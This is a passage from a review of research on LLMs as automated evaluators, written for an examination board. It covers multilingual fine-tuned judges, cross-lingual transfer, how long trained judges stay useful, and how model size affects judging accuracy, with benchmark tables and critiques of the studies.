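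Pombal and colleagues used the same answers to make examples of pairwise comparison. They paired each answer written to deserve a 5 with each of the other four, and the 4 with the 2, and assumed that the answer with the higher score was better. They added 80,000 translations from English, written to five levels of quality in the same way, and the English examples that GPT-4 had produced for Prometheus 2. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on all of this data.

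In one of the French examples, the task is to plan a three-day town festival that would attract the whole community on a budget of 50,000 euros. The rubric, in English, is whether the answer considers people's different abilities, backgrounds and experiences. The answer offers free shuttle buses, reduced prices and activities for every age group. M-Prometheus has to learn to produce feedback that praises these features, notes that the answer could be more explicit about people with disabilities, and ends with a score of 4.

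Claude had instructions to write the festival plan so that it deserved a 4, and no person scored the result. The example is therefore only as good as Claude's ability to write slightly flawed French on purpose. An evaluator trained on such examples learns Claude's distinction between a 4 and a 5, which might differ from a teacher's.

### What the training improved

Pombal and colleagues compared M-Prometheus with GPT-4o and with the Qwen models it was trained from. In MM-Eval, M-RewardBench and RewardBench, the evaluator picks the better of two answers, and the table shows how often it was right. Most of MM-Eval is text by native speakers, in up to 18 languages, while M-RewardBench is a translation of the English RewardBench into 23 languages. LitEval contains machine translations of book passages, and for it the table shows Kendall's tau between the evaluator's ranking and a human one.

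| Evaluator | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | LitEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

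The largest M-Prometheus beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval and on literary translation. It clearly lost to GPT-4o on M-RewardBench, where it also scored slightly below its base model. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, then, the training did not improve the general ability to choose the better answer, as measured by these two RewardBench tests.

Training improved more specific skills. M-Prometheus was strongest on safety, on questions about language itself (such as finding homophones) and on spotting answers that mistakenly mix two languages, while the base models were better at judging ordinary chat. Judging literary translation improved most, and that test also had the most closely related training data. Still, the book passages were new to the model and people made the rankings, so this is good evidence that synthetic examples can improve an evaluator's agreement with people.

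In another test, each evaluator picked the best of 30 answers that a small chatbot had written to the same question in French, Chinese or Hindi. M-Prometheus 14B's picks had an expected win rate of 64% against the chatbot's ordinary answers, compared with 55% for its base model's picks. But an LLM decided the wins, so human readers might not have noticed the same improvement.

### Native examples, translated examples and the base model

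To find out which data mattered, Pombal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the English examples alone and on several mixtures. The last column is the win rate from picking the best of 30 answers.

| Training examples | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | LitEval | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.780 | 0.177 | 55.9% |
| English only | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.284 | 61.4% |
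| English, plus translations into 3 languages | 0.628 | 0.782 | 0.222 | 66.5% |
| English, plus native text in 3 languages | 0.648 | 0.769 | 0.316 | 68.7% |
| English, plus native text in 5 languages | 0.662 | 0.776 | 0.337 | 66.1% |
| English, plus judgments of translations | 0.675 | 0.780 | 0.422 | 59.7% |

Claude wrote the "native" examples directly in the target language. They beat translated examples on every benchmark except M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation. On MM-Eval and LitEval, adding translated examples to the English ones gave worse results than using the English ones alone. Some of the difference between native and translated examples may come from the change of author, though, because GPT-4 wrote the originals of the translated ones.

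The gains on MM-Eval are also small. Training on English examples made the model slightly worse than it was without training, and training on native text in five languages only matched its untrained performance. Training on the judgments of translations helped more, mainly because it taught the model to detect mixed languages.

The choice of base model affected scores on the general benchmarks more than any of these mixtures did. Trained on the same English examples, a Mistral model scored 0.65 on M-RewardBench and Qwen scored 0.78. EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, whose developers put more weight on languages other than English, scored 0.72 and 0.73. A board with a fixed budget might therefore do better to compare several base models before paying for training data. None of M-Prometheus's own examples were in Swahili, although the benchmarks include it.

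Doddapaneni and colleagues built an earlier evaluator, Hercule, by translating the Prometheus scoring examples into German, French, Bengali, Telugu, Urdu and Hindi and training a separate model for each language. The translated examples seemed to work well, but the team tested Hercule only on RECON, which is also translated data. Pombal and colleagues suspect that this explains the good result.

In their own tests, Hercule did fairly well at scoring. It reached 0.35 on LitEval, far above the 0.13 of the English-only Prometheus 2 at the same size, and nearly matched M-Prometheus 7B at picking the best of 30 answers. On MM-Eval it got 49% right, about what guessing would give. Hercule was trained only to score single answers, and that skill didn't carry over to pairwise comparison.

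### English, Spanish and Basque

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested the limits of this kind of training most directly. They translated the 100,000 Prometheus scoring examples into Spanish and Basque and fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3.1, including Latxa, which had already had extra training in Basque.

Zubiaga and colleagues used two test sets. RECON is in-domain (similar to the training data). It has 500 items that GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the training items, with answers intended to deserve each score. FLASK is out-of-domain because its developers collected and scored the answers differently. It has 2,000 items with three human scores each, of which they used the most common. In both tests the evaluator saw a rubric and a reference answer.

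The table shows Latxa's results before and after training on all three languages together. The first four rows give the Pearson correlation with the test's scores, and the last two give the mean squared error.

| Model and test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RECON (correlation) | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
| 70B, RECON (correlation) | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
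| 8B, FLASK (correlation) | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| 70B, FLASK (correlation) | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |
| 8B, FLASK (error) | 3.16 → 3.84 | 2.94 → 4.18 | 3.35 → 3.04 |
| 70B, FLASK (error) | 1.48 → 3.02 | 1.66 → 2.68 | 2.50 → 2.08 |

On RECON in English, the trained 8-billion-parameter model overtook the untrained 70-billion-parameter one and matched GPT-5.2 at 0.84. On FLASK, it was still far behind both. GPT-5.2 reached 0.68 there without this training, and the training lowered the 70-billion-parameter Latxa's score.

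RECON's labels are synthetic, so a correlation of 0.84 means the evaluator recovers GPT-4o's target score well. Only the FLASK figures measure agreement with humans, and 0.39 is poor. From the RECON result alone, a board might conclude that a small trained model was as good as the best commercial one. The two tests differ in both their texts and the source of their scores, so the study doesn't show which difference stopped the gain from carrying over.

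FLASK is also a harder test for all the models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the other test and 0.68 on FLASK, so a lower score on FLASK doesn't by itself show that training failed. The change within each test is better evidence, and for the larger model that change was negative in all three languages.

Even the small model's improvement on FLASK is doubtful. In English and Spanish, training somewhat improved how it ranked the answers but moved its scores further from the human ones. An error of 3.84 means that a score is typically off by about two points on a scale from 1 to 5.

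Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to do the task and so had more to gain from examples. The large model could already do the task, and training mainly made it score more generously, giving more 5s with each pass through the training data. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but fell on factual accuracy and logical correctness. That would make sense if the synthetic examples taught it more about how a good answer looks than about whether the answer is true.

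M-Prometheus had the same problem in this study. In English, its correlation was 0.83 on RECON but 0.34 on FLASK, where the older, English-only Prometheus 2 reached 0.48. In Basque, its correlation on FLASK was 0.23, compared with 0.32 for Prometheus 2. Its strong results on MM-Eval and LitEval therefore don't mean that its scores will match people's on other material.

The paper's tables disagree on some figures. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Latxa has a correlation of 0.46 on RECON in Basque in the table above, but 0.75 in another. Depending on which is right, training added between 0.06 and 0.28 in Basque, the study's only low-resource language. The tables also give different correlations, 0.59 and 0.52, for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on FLASK in English. Both are above the 0.44 it had after training, so training still lowered the correlation, though the loss may be only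 about half as large.

The Spanish and Basque results on FLASK are limited evidence about those languages, because people scored the English answers, while the evaluators read machine translations made by Zubiaga and colleagues. To check translated benchmarks, Zubiaga and colleagues had professionals correct the translation of RECON, and found almost no significant differences between scores on the corrected and uncorrected versions. But as with translated school essays, testing on translated answers provides little evidence of how well evaluators judge spelling or grammar.

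### Which language to train in, and which for the rubric

Zubiaga and colleagues also trained three 8-billion-parameter models on one language at a time. This table gives the average correlation on RECON, so it describes only in-domain performance.

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
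| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training in English, Spanish or Basque helped in the other two languages on average, so the models learned something about the task that doesn't depend on the language. Training on all three gave the best results in Spanish and Basque but somewhat reduced accuracy in English. The combined set was three times as large as each single-language set, though it repeated the same content in each language.

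Training on English alone lowered the ordinary Llama model's correlation in Spanish from 0.67 to 0.45, a drop that the averages don't show. A board that fine-tuned a model on English essays and then used it on Swahili ones could make it worse on the Swahili essays without noticing, because the model's English results would all improve.

Starting from a model proficient in Basque worked better than translating the training data into Basque. Latxa with English examples reached 0.76, while the ordinary Llama with Basque examples reached 0.72. This is encouraging for languages that have a proficient open-weight model but no scored texts. The base model also mattered in M-Prometheus, but there Qwen did better than EuroLLM and Aya, which cover more languages, so general ability and knowledge of the language both seem to matter.

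Finally, Zubiaga and colleagues compared translating the whole prompt with translating only the instruction and the answer, which left the rubric and everything else in English. On RECON, the English rubric worked better. When the test prompts had English rubrics, models trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for models trained on fully translated data.

They recommend English rubrics on this basis, but the FLASK results don't support the advice. Correlations on FLASK differed little between most combinations, and models trained with English rubrics gave more extreme scores, mostly 1s and 5s. With English rubrics at test time, their mean squared error was 4.42, compared with 2.96 for models trained on fully translated data. A board with a Swahili rubric would need to try it in both languages.

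### Are fine-tuned evaluators too narrow?

These results fit a broader criticism that fine-tuned evaluators are narrow classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories learned from examples. Such an evaluator would recognise good and bad answers in the style of its training data but couldn't apply a rubric it had never seen. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that existing judge models generalise poorly and work only with particular prompts or datasets.

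Some of their evidence comes from an instruction-following test, on which Qwen2.5-7B scored 73% and RISE-Judge, an evaluator other researchers built from the same model, scored 44%. Training made RISE-Judge much better at choosing between answers, but a model that has become worse at following instructions in general is likely to struggle with an unfamiliar rubric too.

Prometheus 2 shows the problem from another side. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report from the company Atla on its own evaluator, compares small judges on 11 benchmarks. Prometheus 2, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.52 over the three types of task, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.66 with no training as an evaluator. On FLASK, Prometheus 2 was slightly ahead, at 0.47 to 0.45. It fell far behind on yes-or-no questions, with 49% and 39% correct on two benchmarks where Llama had 89% and 76%. Its developers had trained it to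 give scores and to compare pairs, so those were a new kind of task for it. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Prometheus 2 started from an older and weaker Mistral model.)

### Training on a wider range of tasks

If narrow training is the cause, wider training should help. Atla fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets covering direct scores, pairwise comparisons and yes-or-no labels. For each example, an LLM wrote one argument for the correct judgment and one for a wrong judgment, such as a score of 4 or 5 when the correct score was 2. The training combined direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely, with a term that rewards the model for reproducing the better output.

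The resulting evaluator, Selene Mini, averaged 0.76 over the three task types, compared with 0.66 for its base model and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. It improved on 10 of the 11 benchmarks, none of which had supplied its training data. Its correlation on FLASK rose from 0.45 to 0.61. In its report, Atla doesn't specify whether the FLASK scores it used came from people, so these correlations can't be compared directly with Zubiaga and colleagues', but the gain is much larger than the one from Prometheus examples alone.

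Training raised the evaluator's agreement with expert labels in two tests, from 66% to 72% on answers to financial questions and from 64% to 74% on conversations between a medical chatbot and a simulated patient. Both subjects were new to the evaluator, and the comparison is with the same model before training, so these results are the strongest evidence here that training can improve evaluation on subjects outside the training data.

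Wider training didn't close the gap with large models. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.78 without any training as an evaluator and reached 0.69 on FLASK. The training also excluded languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, because Atla removed all examples with characters outside the Latin and Greek alphabets. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, but the report has no results for it.

Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach with CompassJudger-2, which they built from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They replaced old judgments in public datasets with new ones from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept only those that matched human labels. They added judgments of answers to knowledge and mathematics questions, again discarding the wrong ones, and mixed in general instruction data so that the model would keep its other skills. This last step seems to have worked, since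 CompassJudger-2 scored 74% on the instruction test, about the same as its base model.

After training, the small evaluator's average over four judging benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 72.1, level with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which are many times larger. About two thirds of the improvement comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 23% to 63%. Some of JudgeBench's questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and the training data included judged answers to MMLU, so this benchmark is fairly close to the training data. On JudgerBenchV2, which covers ten everyday uses of chatbots, the score rose only from 57.1 to 60.5. The correct answers there are the majority verdicts of three large models, not human judgments.

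Both evaluators weaken the claim that small fine-tuned models must be narrow. But they don't show that a board could get similar breadth by training on a single set of essays, because their breadth came from hundreds of thousands of varied examples, nearly all for judging chatbots.

### Newer answers and new questions

Even an evaluator trained for the right task may become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this by training judges on answers from older models and then having them judge answers from newer ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

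Each item was a pair of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders, which random guessing achieves a quarter of the time. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments for training, and known solutions showed which judgments were correct. Singh and colleagues tried training on only the correct judgments, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, and a combination of the two. These are the combination's results on questions that were not in the training data, with accuracy on older models' answers first and on newer models' answers second.

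| Judge | No training | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8%, 27.8% | 58.5%, 55.3% | 57.6%, 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8%, 29.1% | 56.7%, 53.3% | 58.8%, 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8%, 38.0% | 71.4%, 65.2% | 68.5%, 71.1% |

Across the three training methods, judges trained on older answers did 1 to 6 points worse on newer ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are not future-proof, but much of the drop may have nothing to do with the age of the training data. Untrained judges also did 3 to 5 points worse on the newer answers, which suggests that the newer pairs of answers are harder to judge, perhaps because newer models' mistakes are less obvious.

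The gain from retraining on newer answers, which ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, is a better measure because the test stays the same. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6 to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its table of raw accuracies shows 4.4 for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral-8B with the combined method.) Outdated data therefore lowers accuracy, but only modestly compared with how much training raises it. Even with old data, the two 8-billion-parameter judges got over half of the newer pairs right, compared with under 30% before training.

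Retraining on newer data changed accuracy on the older answers only slightly, by between −3 and +2 points. Singh and colleagues also tried briefly training the old judge on newer answers, which they describe as a more balanced way to adapt, but the gains on new questions were small. With DPO, this update raised Llama's accuracy on newer answers from 33.9% to 37.2% and Mistral-24B's from 65.4% to 66.1%, and left Ministral's unchanged. Training from scratch on the newer answers gave 40.9% for Llama, 69.7% for Mistral-24B and 59.2% for Ministral.

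New questions caused a clearer problem. Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers with the combined method, judged 81.3% of pairs correctly when the question had appeared in training with different answers, but 71.1% when the question was new. Before training, it scored 37.7% and 38.0% on the same two sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The judge had evidently learned something about the particular questions as well as about judging. Smaller judges trained with the same method scored about 5 or 6 points lower on new questions.

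This second result should worry an examination board more, because the board sets new questions every year, while pupils don't change from year to year as language models do. The board would have to test a trained evaluator on questions left out of the training data, or the results would overstate how well it would mark the real exam. Results might differ between essays and mathematics, and Singh and colleagues found smaller losses from newer answers on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between their answers and those of 2026 models could be wider than the one tested.

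### Using English scores in other languages

A board may have human scores in English but none in Swahili. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) uses the English scores without fine-tuning the LLM. Like RULERS, its method breaks the judgment into questions and learns how to combine the answers, but it learns this in one language and applies it in others.

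They tested it on faithfulness to a source. An LLM first names about five aspects of the task, such as factual accuracy and degree of certainty, and writes several questions in English about each. One asks whether a summary presents something as definite when the article calls it possible. The LLM then reads each text in its own language and answers every question with a score from 1 to 10. If $Q_j$ is the set of questions about aspect $j$ and $z_i$ is the score on question $i$, the text's score for that aspect is the average

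$$s_j = \frac{1}{|Q_j|}\sum_{i \in Q_j} z_i .$$

A very small neural network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, turns these averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. Sheth and colleagues train it on English texts with human labels and then use it unchanged for every other language. Its estimate of how much each kind of fault should count therefore carries over from English. The method can't help much if the LLM handles the Swahili text poorly.

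The table shows results on mFACE, a set of news summaries with human labels. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%. In each cell, the first figure is for asking the LLM directly for a verdict and the second is for the new method.

| Model | French | Spanish | Swahili | Amharic | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
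| Qwen3-235B | 74.3 → 82.4 | 77.9 → 85.5 | 73.0 → 79.0 | 54.7 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 67.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0 → 82.4 | 85.1 → 85.6 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 64.1 → 64.4 | 67.6 → 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 → 68.4 | 76.0 → 78.9 | 72.3 → 73.4 | 56.6 → 57.7 | 63.5 → 61.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.7 → 79.0 | 78.0 → 82.0 | 79.2 → 82.7 | 59.4 → 61.2 | 65.6 → 68.1 |

With Qwen3-235B, the method raised the mFACE average over all eight languages from 70.1 to 74.9, while the best competing method, a checklist called RocketEval, reached 72.0. On a second dataset, of answers based on retrieved passages in German, French, Spanish and Hindi, it raised the average from 76.7 to 81.6. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it added at most half a point in any language. That model averaged about 74.5 on mFACE with a direct prompt alone, so switching to it from Qwen3-235B improved the score nearly as much as applying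 the method to Qwen3-235B.

The figures for those two models are oddly similar. With the new method, they differ by at most half a point in all 12 combinations of dataset and language, although repeated runs with Qwen3-235B varied by about 0.4 to 1.4 points. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results for gpt-oss-20b may be more useful. It is the smallest model in the study, though somewhat larger than a typical small evaluator, and its accuracy in Swahili rose to 82.7%, the highest of any model.

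The comparison was unfair in the same way as the main one for RULERS, because the competing methods had no human labels to learn from. Sheth and colleagues measured part of the labels' effect by asking the LLM to combine its own answers into a verdict without the English labels. That version reached 74.3 on mFACE, so the labels added only 0.6 points and most of the gain came from the questions. On the retrieved passages it reached 77.2, and nearly all the gain came from the labels. Where the labels helped, performance levelled off after 20% to 30% of the English training data.

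The same weights may not suit every language. Sheth and colleagues estimated how much each question contributed to the human verdicts in each language. On mFACE, keeping only the ten questions that mattered most in English tended to reduce accuracy more for the languages that differed most from English. Burmese was one of the languages least like English, and with Qwen3-235B it was the only one where simply asking for a verdict worked better. Faithfulness is a fairly universal standard, because the evaluator can check a text against its source in any language. Teachers of English and Swahili may disagree much more about how far a weak conclusion or an informal phrase should lower an essay's mark, and using weights learned from English essays would apply the English teachers' preferences to Swahili essays.

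## Whether larger models are more reliable evaluators

An examination board that wants to run an evaluator on its own machines has to decide how large a model it needs. "Reliable" could mean that an evaluator gives accurate verdicts, keeps its verdicts when someone rewords the instructions, or can apply a long, detailed rubric. A larger model may be better in only some of these respects.

### Checking answers against a key

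Laddha and colleagues tested 16 models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and no special training as evaluators. Two student models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, each answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the judges. Each judge was given the question, the correct answer and a student's answer, and judged whether the student was right. A program determined the true verdict by comparing the student's final answer with the correct one. Most judges did this twice, once with a limit of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for the reply and once with a limit of 8,192, which left room to reason first.

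The table shows some of the judges. Its last two columns give the Spearman correlations of the judges' scores with human scores for SummEval's summaries and with two larger models' scores for MT-Bench conversations.

| Judge | Parameters | Ten-token verdict | Reasoned verdict | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
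| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | – | 88.2% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

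Only the smallest models were very bad at checking answers, and above about 4 billion parameters, size hardly mattered. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, did best at 89.6%, and Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of it with about a quarter of the parameters. Model family mattered more than size, since Phi-4-mini beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B by 11 points on quick verdicts.

Combining small judges by majority vote added almost nothing. The best vote of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. Debate, in which three judges read one another's reasons and could revise their verdicts for up to five rounds, lowered scores. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% this way, compared with 87.8% for a single copy, and the best mixed team scored 84.5%. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, wrong arguments from the others swayed a correct judge 35% to 40% of the time.

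### A judge that always says "correct"

The students got most questions right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. Laddha and colleagues don't report that baseline, but it follows from their figures for each set of questions. If set $d$ has $n_d$ questions and the two students answered shares $a_d$ and $b_d$ of them correctly, the baseline is

$$\sum_d \frac{n_d}{32{,}412}\cdot\frac{a_d+b_d}{2} \approx 0.684 .$$

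The stronger student was right 78.4% of the time and the weaker one 58.4%. Llama-3.2-1B scored below 68.4% even when it could reason, and Qwen3-0.6B fell just short of 68.4% with ten tokens. Phi-4 closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and Phi-4-mini closed 63%.

The baseline varies a lot between sets of questions:

| Questions | Always "correct" | Phi-4-mini, ten tokens | Phi-4, ten tokens | Qwen3-14B, reasoned |
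|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Altered school mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 69.7% | 95.3% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Science, easier (ARC-Easy) | 85.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 80.7% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| Sentence endings (HellaSwag) | 61.4% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
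| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 73.0% | 91.8% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60.2% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 85.9% |

On the easier science questions, the best judges beat the baseline by only three points. The strongest judges also reach nearly the same scores, about 88% on science and just under 80% on sentence endings, whether or not they reason first. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores on sentence endings to a need for common sense. This explanation is hard to accept because the judge is given the correct option and only has to compare it with the student's choice.

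Errors by the marking program may partly explain why the models with 4 and 14 billion parameters score almost the same. The program has to find the student's final choice in a free-form answer, and the paper reports how often it found a choice but not how often it found the right one. If some of the "true" verdicts are wrong, every accurate judge loses points on the same answers. Even a much larger model would then face the same limit on its score, and the near-tie would be weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it appears.

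A more basic weakness is that Laddha and colleagues concluded that reliable evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models without testing any. They left them out because of cost and the difficulty of reproducing results. They did show that a model of about 4 billion parameters can compare an answer with a key nearly as well as one of 14 billion. That would help an exam board mark short-answer questions, though not essays.

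### Scoring summaries and conversations

Size mattered more on SummEval, where the judges had no reference answer. Correlation with human scores rose steadily with model size within the Qwen3 family, and was much lower for Phi-4-mini than for Phi-4. Phi-4's average correlation of 0.52 is about what G-Eval reached with GPT-4 in 2023 (0.514), though the two studies may have computed the average differently.

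Most of the better judges were weakest on fluency. Phi-4's correlation was 0.42 on fluency and 0.62 on coherence. Some judges ranked summaries fairly well but gave them scores that were too high or too low. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a variant of Phi-4, had a correlation of 0.49 and a mean squared error of 2.4, so it was typically off by about a point and a half on a five-point scale. A board could correct some of this error by calibrating the scores.

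The order changed on MT-Bench, where Phi-4, the best at checking answers, came ninth with a correlation of 0.21, and Phi-4-Reasoning, which builds on the same model but always reasons at length, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues suggest that checking an answer is mostly comparison, while rating a whole conversation requires weighing depth, style and coherence, which reasoning helps with. With scores reduced to "good" (4 or 5) or "not good", Phi-4 matched the larger models 72% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.04, so it probably put nearly every conversation in the same group.

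But the reference scores for these conversations came from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, not from people, and both models used the same prompt as the small judges. The seven judges that matched them best can all reason before answering, as gpt-oss-120b does, and four are earlier Qwen models, so they may have agreed with the larger models partly because they resemble them. On SummEval, where people supplied the scores, Phi-4 did slightly better than Phi-4-Reasoning. This doesn't rule out Laddha and colleagues' explanation, because judging summaries and judging conversations are different tasks. But a correlation of 0.57 with two other models isn't evidence of agreement with people.

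There were also only 80 conversations, so each correlation has a margin of error of up to about 0.2. The gap between first and ninth place is probably real, but the order of the top four could easily change with another 80 conversations.

### Judging without the correct answer

Norman and colleagues provide the missing comparison with large models by giving 21 general models the same pairs of answers from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench (which mixes several kinds of comparison). The table gives Cohen's kappa for some of the judges.

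| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 2025 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
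| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.10 behind the best judge at predicting human preferences, but almost 0.6 behind at finding the correct answer. This fits the results of Laddha and colleagues, whose small judges did well at assessing correctness when they could look up the answer.

Parameter count alone doesn't explain the gap. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 did no better than Qwen 3 8B despite having nearly nine times as many parameters, and GPT-4o did only slightly better. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. The high-scoring models all date from 2025 or 2026, so improvements in training seem to matter at least as much as size. Companies rarely publish the size of closed models, so the two effects are hard to separate. A board also can't count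 on fine-tuning to make up for size, because Zubiaga and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 70-billion-parameter one on FLASK.

The gap between larger and smaller models is narrower on easier judgments. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on 534 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply encourages harm or could damage a brand. They scored each model by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the bad replies and rarely flags good ones. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.96. Several open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or more came close, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 14B.

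Biskupski and Kleber's first round eliminated every model of 8 billion parameters or fewer except Qwen2.5 7B, even though they held small models to a lower standard. It also eliminated two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8x7B. They dropped Phi-4 because it was slow and no more accurate than similar models. One annotator supplied all the labels, and the strongest models in the study date from 2024, so the result is best read as evidence about simple judgments by models of that generation.

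Newer models make few mistakes when grading answers to even very hard questions if they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B, check 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in many subjects. Average accuracy was 96.5%. This somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because for 553 of the answers the true verdict was taken to be the one given by at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings. Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors that involved accepting a wrong answer varied by up to 56 percentage points between models.

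The newest or best-known large model isn't always the one that agrees most with human raters. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most with human raters overall, while GPT-5 agreed least on every part, behind even Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. *CultureConverse* (2026), which tests how well chatbots help with questions about East and Southeast Asian cultures, compared 11 judges with human scores, and GPT-5 mini came closest.

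Even the largest models still have difficulty matching expert judgment. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave LLM judges the same pairs of medical answers that specialists had compared. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best but ranked the others differently. The two judges closest to the specialists were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, whose rankings had average correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 with the specialists' rankings. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

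### How long the evaluator should reason

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. The judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, with each pair presented in both orders, so guessing gives 50%. With reasoning off, the paper also tested adding a rubric or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

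| Model and method | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
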